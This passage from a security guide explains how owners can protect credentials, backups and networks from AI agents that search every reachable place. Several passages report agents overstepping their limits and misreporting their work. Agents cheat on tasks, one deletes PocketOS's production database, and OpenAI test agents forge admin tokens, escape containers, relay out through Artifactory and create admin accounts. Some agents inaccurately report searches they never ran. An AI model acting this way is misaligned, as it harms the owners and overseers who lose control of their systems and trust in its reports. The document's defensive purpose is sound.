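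Training can make a large difference, since some models in Ozer and Nti's experiment never cheated and another always did. This effect may not carry over from one kind of task to another. The Claude models that never cheated were writing code, while Claude Mythos 5, from the same developer, took most of the out-of-bounds actions in AISI's July security tests. AISI notes that people reported cheating by leading models more than a year ago, and says that training it away "may not be easy".

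### What a hundredfold reduction leaves

Suppose agents go out of bounds in 1 run in 100, and better prompts and training cut that to 1 in 10,000. A company that runs 300 agent tasks a week would go from about 156 cases a year to one or two. For many companies that would be a very good result, but a developer or cloud provider with millions of daily runs would still have hundreds of cases a day.

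The rate left after a reduction depends as much on the starting rate as on the size of the reduction. If agents in OpenAI's test initially compromised infrastructure in 1 run in 5, a hundredfold reduction would leave 1 in 500, or 2,000 in a million runs. The starting rate is probably much higher for hard security tasks than for office work, so the remaining rate in one setting is a poor guide to the rate in the other.

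Low rates are also hard to confirm. If testers see no cases in *n* independent runs, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Ozer and Nti's 280 clean runs are therefore consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs. The tasks would also have to resemble the company's own, and the model must not behave better because it has detected the test.

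Not all of the remaining cases will be serious, and in many the agent may only look in an unrelated folder. But one agent deleted PocketOS's production database in a single run, even though its instructions forbade destructive commands.

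## Which protections hold against an agent that looks everywhere?

A protection holds if an agent that knows the exact location of every file, page and service still can't read, change or delete anything it shouldn't. Owners need such protections when they can't count on things staying hidden or on the agent's restraint.

The list has to include credentials. McDaniel (2026) argues in *AI Insider Threat* that agents act through every credential they can find, so the permissions an owner deliberately gives an agent cover only part of what it can do. The owner can work out the rest by listing everything the agent can open under its own account, adding whatever the credentials in those files open, and repeating this for any new credentials until nothing new turns up. In the tea shop, an agent with permission to read the website's files can open the stock script. The token in that script opens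 the hosting account, which contains the customer database and perhaps a key for the shop's payment service.

### How many credentials are lying around

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Of the leaked secrets that worked in 2022, 64% still worked in January 2026, compared with 77% of secrets leaked in 2025. If the two groups are comparable, most owners who replace a leaked credential do so within about a year, and most who haven't replaced it by then never do.

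Many of the 28.65 million may be harmless, because the count includes passwords that nobody can test from outside. Truffle Security counted only credentials that still worked and found 543,699, so at least that many were usable in July 2026.

A company's own agents can also read places that outsiders can't, and secrets are more common there. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. About 28% of the leaks it handled were only in chat and other office tools, so a search of the code would have missed them.

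Since February 2024, GitHub has by default blocked programmers from publishing any secret it recognises, unless they override the block. Truffle Security estimates that this roughly halves the rate at which recognised types reach public code. But 51.8% of the credentials that still worked were of types the block doesn't cover. GitHub leaves out some Google keys on purpose, because a key meant to appear in a web page with a map looks just like one that gives paid access to an AI model.

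Coding agents can add to the problem by copying secrets into new files. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) describes a study by Apiiro, a software security company. Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to query a database, and the agent proposes a command that contains the database password. If the programmer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the approval in a settings file in the project's folder. If the approval covers that exact command instead of a general pattern, the file will contain the password.

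Claude Code tells Git to ignore this file, but only on that programmer's computer, and the instruction has no effect if the project already includes the file. Apiiro found 104,185 public copies. Of these, 1,122 (1.1%) contained secrets, with 1,379 different ones in total, including 379 database passwords. Older versions contained 734 more, usually because somebody had since deleted the file. Apiiro didn't test whether the secrets worked, though one company it notified confirmed that its key worked.

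The 1.1% figure understates the risk for people who use the agent heavily, because the settings file grows with every saved approval. The German news article *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes. *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (TechTalks, 2026) had reported months earlier, in April, that 428 published code packages included the settings file and that 33 of the files held working credentials.

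### Keeping the item out of reach

Keeping an item out of every place the agent can reach protects it even if the agent learns where it is. ProjectDiscovery runs its tests in a separate private cloud network and leaves out every service the tests don't need. Its agents repeatedly searched for a version control system and failed because there was none, so more steps, money or runs wouldn't have helped.

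Keeping information out of an agent's reach is hard because copies accumulate. ProjectDiscovery's agents found one task's original source code online, and Endor Labs' agent found the finished Mako library in a testing tool's folder.

Giving the agent a new workspace is often easier than cleaning up an old one. The owner can copy in only the files the task needs, leave out the version history, and start the agent without the usual environment variables. But a programmer's agent often needs the version history to understand why the code looks as it does.

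An agent may also need to use a credential without needing to read it. The owner can keep the credential in a separate program, called a broker, that runs outside the agent's environment. The agent sends the broker a request such as "set the stock of green tea to 40". The broker checks the request against a list of allowed operations, adds the credential, forwards the request and returns the result. The agent can then search its whole environment without finding the credential, unless the broker prints it in an error message. But the agent can still misuse any operation the broker allows, for example by setting the stock of every tea to zero.

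### Checks and narrow permissions

Most items have to stay in the system because somebody needs them. Access control can protect them from an agent that looks everywhere, if the check works correctly and the agent can't reach a credential that satisfies it.

Sometimes the check itself is faulty. On 26 June, agents in OpenAI's tests had only the shared Artifactory credential, which let them fetch packages. One agent used it to get a refresh token, which a program exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. The agent submitted the genuine refresh token with a forged administrator's token. A server signs its tokens so that it can recognise forgeries, and Artifactory should have rejected this one because its signature was invalid. Instead, it returned a new administrator's token with a valid signature.

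Unknown flaws like this one are hard to prevent, but ProjectDiscovery's researcher estimates that misconfigurations are 10 to 100 times as common as software flaws, and blames them for most of the company's own cases. In one, an agent logged in to an internal service using the service's default password, which an owner can change in a minute.

In the attack on Hugging Face, narrow permissions kept one agent from listing other systems or reading stored secrets, but agents with broader credentials got much further. Narrow permissions therefore help only if they apply to every credential the agent can reach.

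A token can limit which resources the holder may use, which operations they may carry out, where requests may come from, and how long the access lasts. The Railway tokens available to PocketOS limited only the resources. Each agent should also have its own token. With a shared one, an owner can't cut off one agent without cutting off all of them, and can't easily tell which agent did what.

Where the agent runs matters as much as the token it receives. An agent on a programmer's laptop can often use the programmer's saved logins as well as its own. GitGuardian analysed machines compromised in Shai-Hulud 2, an attack that spread through code packages, and found more than ten secrets on 44% of them. Most of the machines were automated build servers rather than personal computers, so moving an agent to a company server doesn't necessarily help.

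An owner can also check the agent's actions before they happen. McDaniel recommends doing this with fixed hooks, which are small programs that block any action that breaks a rule. They are more dependable than a prompt because the agent can't ignore them. But a hook that blocks the usual command for reading a file may miss a script that does the same thing, so denying the agent permission to read the file is safer.

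OpenAI offers a more flexible check called auto-review, in which a second model reviews any action that needs extra permissions. In the company's preliminary experiments on recorded runs from the July incident, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. But an agent that uses permissions it already has may never trigger a review, so auto-review doesn't make up for permissions that are too broad.

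### Credentials that stop working

Credentials can expire, as password reset links do. An agent that finds an old copy of an expired credential can't use it. If the 2022 secrets in GitGuardian's count had expired after 90 days, none would have worked in 2026.

Making credentials expire doesn't help much if the agent finds a fresh copy. The intruders who used ARTEX were copying data from a key vault five minutes after their search began, so a credential valid for an hour would have lasted long enough. An agent that controls a server can also keep collecting the new credentials that the server receives. Expiry also depends on the system refusing to issue long-lived credentials. On 9 July, OpenAI's agents found a part of Artifactory that gave anyone who asked an access token valid for a year, without requiring a login.

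When a credential leaks before it expires, the owner has to revoke it by telling the service to stop accepting it. According to The Hacker News, Apiiro advises replacing every credential the settings file has ever held before cleaning up the files, because old versions and other people's copies of the project still contain those credentials.

Owners put off replacing credentials because doing so can break the programs that use them, as GitGuardian notes. If there is no sign of a leak, the owner can avoid an outage by creating a second credential, moving each program to it, checking that nothing still uses the old one, and then revoking the old one. If the credential is already public, revoking it at once is usually worth an outage.

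A leaked credential may stay valid unless its owner revokes it. GitHub forwards some leaked tokens to the companies that issued them but doesn't require those companies to revoke them. Truffle Security found a working Amazon cloud key in a file that had not changed since November 2009.

Revoking one credential may also not be enough after an intrusion. An agent that has taken a server's signing key can keep producing new administrator tokens, and an agent with administrator rights can create accounts. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. To lock out an intruder, the owner has to revoke the stolen tokens, replace the signing key and remove any accounts the intruder created.

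### Encryption with the key somewhere else

Encryption protects a file even if the agent finds it, as long as the agent can't get the key. With a sound algorithm and a random 128-bit key, guessing the key is as hopeless as guessing a random UUID. The owner then has to protect only the key, which is small and easier to keep out of reach than the file.

In the cases where agents got past encryption, the key was stored near the encrypted data. OpenAI's BrowseComp answers were in the same file as their password, and OpenAI's agents found Artifactory's encrypted signing key in the same cache as the material for decrypting it. Leaving a backup's password in a script beside the encrypted backup would be the same mistake.

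An agent can still read encrypted data when the key is held in a separate service. A program that uses the data has to obtain the key or ask the service to decrypt the data, and an agent that takes over the program can do the same. Encryption therefore works best for data that running programs don't need, such as old backups. The tea shop's website could encrypt each backup with a public key, which can't decrypt it, while the owner keeps the private key, which can, on a device at home. An agent that controlled the whole website couldn't read the old backups, but it could still delete them.

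### Networks that share a service

Network isolation is meant to stop an agent from contacting an outside system even if it knows the address. But isolated computers usually share some services, and if one of those services can reach the internet, the agent may be able to use it as a relay.

OpenAI's tests had this weakness. The company used Artifactory partly as a security measure, so that sandboxes could install packages without contacting public sites themselves. On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked that attempt, but the agent then got out through Artifactory, a route the controls did not cover.

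Repairing known flaws in the shared service didn't contain the agents for long. OpenAI took Artifactory offline on 5 July, then rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new runs, and blocked the requests that agents had exploited. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed. OpenAI resumed its security tests on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July agents reached a public website again. OpenAI blocked the sandboxes' access to Artifactory on 20 July and later removed the service from that environment.

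The barrier between a sandbox and the machine it runs on can also fail. Containers on one machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system. On 19 July, agents used a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take control of the machine, which let them move to other machines. In another run that day, agents gained control of a cluster and then created load balancers, which pass traffic from the internet to internal servers. This may have exposed part of OpenAI's test infrastructure to the internet.

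OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, which have their own kernels. One layer of network controls surrounds each sandbox and another surrounds the cluster, so an agent that breaks out of a virtual machine should still be unable to leave the network. High-risk runs can no longer reach the internet, even indirectly, except through a restricted service that supplies cached pages for particular jobs. The company is also limiting outbound connections to approved destinations, adding controls to stop programs from changing their own network limits, and adding decoys.

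OpenAI argues that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". Adding controls helps most when they fail for different reasons. If two controls each fail in 1 run in 100 and the failures are independent, both fail in 1 run in 10,000. But if half of the failures come from one shared fault that disables both controls, both fail in about 1 run in 200. An agent that looks for such a fault will get past both controls more often than that. OpenAI describes what its changes are meant to achieve but gives no test results for them.

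Isolating a network from the outside doesn't isolate the systems inside it from each other. ProjectDiscovery's network had no public access, but one agent could read the service that recorded every task, and others broke into a neighbouring task. A recording service could prevent the first problem by accepting new records from a sandbox but never returning old ones. To prevent the second, the network would have to block connections between tasks, even to machines whose names the agent isn't supposed to know.

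### Limits on steps, money and requests

A cap on an agent's steps does not hold. An agent that knows where something is may need only one step to reach it, and PocketOS lost its database to a single request. A cap is useful alongside a real check because it shortens the search, but it is a poor replacement for one.

ProjectDiscovery capped its agents at 60 model calls, and sometimes at 60 or 120 minutes, mainly to save money and because a run of a thousand steps is much harder for people to review than one of a hundred. The company also says these limits partly explain why none of its cases became as serious as OpenAI's. That is plausible, since in Anthropic's tests Claude Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions before it turned to a real company. But even with the limits, ProjectDiscovery's agents found solutions to other tasks.

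A cap on each run also loses its effect if agents can leave notes for each other. Thirty agents that each run for 60 steps and share what they learn have 1,800 steps between them. An owner who relies on caps should erase, before each new run, any storage that agents can write to.

Limits at the resource are stronger, because they apply to everyone who makes a request. Suppose a four-digit code protects the tea shop's refunds. At 2.6 guesses a second, the rate Georgiev and Shmatikov reached against bit.ly, a searcher would find the code in about half an hour on average. If the server accepted only five wrong guesses an hour, the average would be about six weeks, which would give the owner time to notice. The limit has to apply to the code rather than to each network address, because a searcher can use many addresses. But anyone can then lock out the staff by guessing wrong on purpose, a problem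 that a longer code avoids.

### Backups that the same credential can't delete

A backup protects against deletion only if whoever can delete the original can't also delete the copy. At PocketOS, one request deleted both. A backup must survive even when an agent knows where the backup is stored and has the most powerful credential on the server.

An owner can protect backups from deletion by keeping them in an account with another company and giving the server a credential that can add new files but can't overwrite or delete old ones. Some storage services also let the owner set a retention period, during which nobody can delete a file. With daily backups and a 30-day retention period, the owner loses at most about a day's data if the server's files are deleted.

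Slow damage is harder to repair. If an agent corrupts the stock counts and nobody notices for 40 days, every copy from the last 30 days contains the error, and the service may already have removed the older ones. An owner should also practise restoring a backup, since an untested file may be incomplete. A backup is also one more copy of the data that an agent could find, like the tea shop's forgotten archive, which somebody made as a sensible precaution.

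### Repairing the tea shop

The owner starts with the backup because anyone can download it now. Moving backup-old.zip out of the public folder takes a minute. The owner then checks the server logs to see whether strangers have requested the file. If they have, or if the logs don't go back far enough to tell, the owner has to assume that someone has the customer data and find out whether the law requires the shop to tell its customers. The owner also replaces any passwords or keys in the archive, and stores new encrypted backups with a separate company, using a credential that can only add files.

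The refund endpoint needs a separate login for each employee, because everyone with a copy of the phone app would have any single key built into it. For each request, the server checks that this employee may issue refunds, that the order exists, that nobody has refunded it already, and that the amount is no higher than the customer paid. It sends the money only to the original card. Once refunds pass a daily total, the owner has to approve each one. The owner can then describe the endpoint in the shop's documentation, because these protections don't depend on keeping it secret.

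If nothing runs the stock script any more, the owner cancels its token and deletes the script. If the shop still needs the script, the owner creates a database account that can change only the table of stock counts, and saves the new password where only the script can read it. The owner then switches the script to that account and cancels the old token as soon as the script works. Cancelling the token makes any copies in the version history harmless.

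The owner's agent gets a separate account. It can read the website's settings and error logs, but not the mailbox, the customer table or the place that stores the script's password. It asks if it needs anything else. The accountant gets a login for the sales records instead of a capability URL in an email.

The owner can check the repairs by making the requests that a well-informed agent would make:

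| Request | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for backup-old.zip without logging in | Server sends the customer database | Not found |
| Send a refund request without a login | Server pays | Refused |
| Refund the same order twice from a staff account | Server pays twice | Second request refused |
| Use the hosting token from an old copy of the stock script | Full control of the account | Refused |
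| Delete the customer table with the script's credential | Table deleted | Refused |
| Delete last night's backup with any credential on the server | Backup deleted | Refused |

The owner should try the deletions on a test copy of the shop, in case a repair doesn't work.

Someone who steals an employee's login can still issue refunds up to the daily limit, and an agent that takes over the stock script can still enter false counts. These losses are small enough for the shop to survive, and the owner can restore the correct counts from a backup. The unusual port and table names can stay, because the shop's security no longer depends on them.

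### Searching your own systems first

An owner can have an agent look for stray secrets before somebody else's agent does. GitGuardian's experiment with ARTEX, which Antipov describes, is a useful model because the agent needed no specialised scanner. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to attack its research systems regularly, because several small changes that each seem harmless can make a safe system unsafe.

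The search agent should have the same read permissions as the company's everyday agents, so that it finds what they could find. But it should work on an offline copy, because it might otherwise use a credential it discovers. The owner can ask it to report each secret's location and type without printing the secret, which would put another copy in the agent's logs. The owner then looks up what each credential can do, revokes or narrows it, and searches again.

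The agent needs to be told about places it may not think to search, such as leftover Git commits, the settings folders of coding agents, installed packages and old chat messages. The owner should also run an ordinary secret scanner, but Cornelißen reports that two widely used ones, gitleaks and TruffleHog, both missed 215 of the 1,122 Claude Code files with secrets (19%). They mostly look for the formats of known keys, so they can miss a password typed into a database command, which can look like an ordinary word. An agent that reads the whole command has a better chance of recognising it.

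If the search finds nothing, the owner should first check that the agent searched. In six of the 15 runs in GitGuardian's experiment, the agent never did. The agent's own summary isn't enough, since agents sometimes report work inaccurately. When Amazon investigated attacks by AI agents, it could not independently confirm everything the agents had written in their logs, according to Antipov. A record of the commands the agent ran is better evidence.

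An owner can roughly measure how thorough an agent's search was by planting fake credentials. Suppose the owner plants ten fakes, and the agent finds eight, along with four real credentials. If real credentials are as easy to find as fakes, the agent finds about 80% of them, so there are probably about five, including one it missed. If the agent finds eight fakes and no real credentials, the result is encouraging, but a search that thorough would still miss a single real credential one time in five.

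The estimate is too optimistic if the owner plants the fakes in obvious places. Repeating the search may not help, because all nine of GitGuardian's searches missed the same detached commit. A different model or a scanner is more likely to find what the first agent missed.

A clean result also applies only to the permissions the agent had and the day it ran. A new employee may paste a password into a chat the next day, and an intruder who gains administrator rights can read files that the search agent could not. A search also can't find copies that have already left the system. If someone downloaded the tea shop's backup last year, the customer data is still on that person's computer, even if the shop's own server is now clean.
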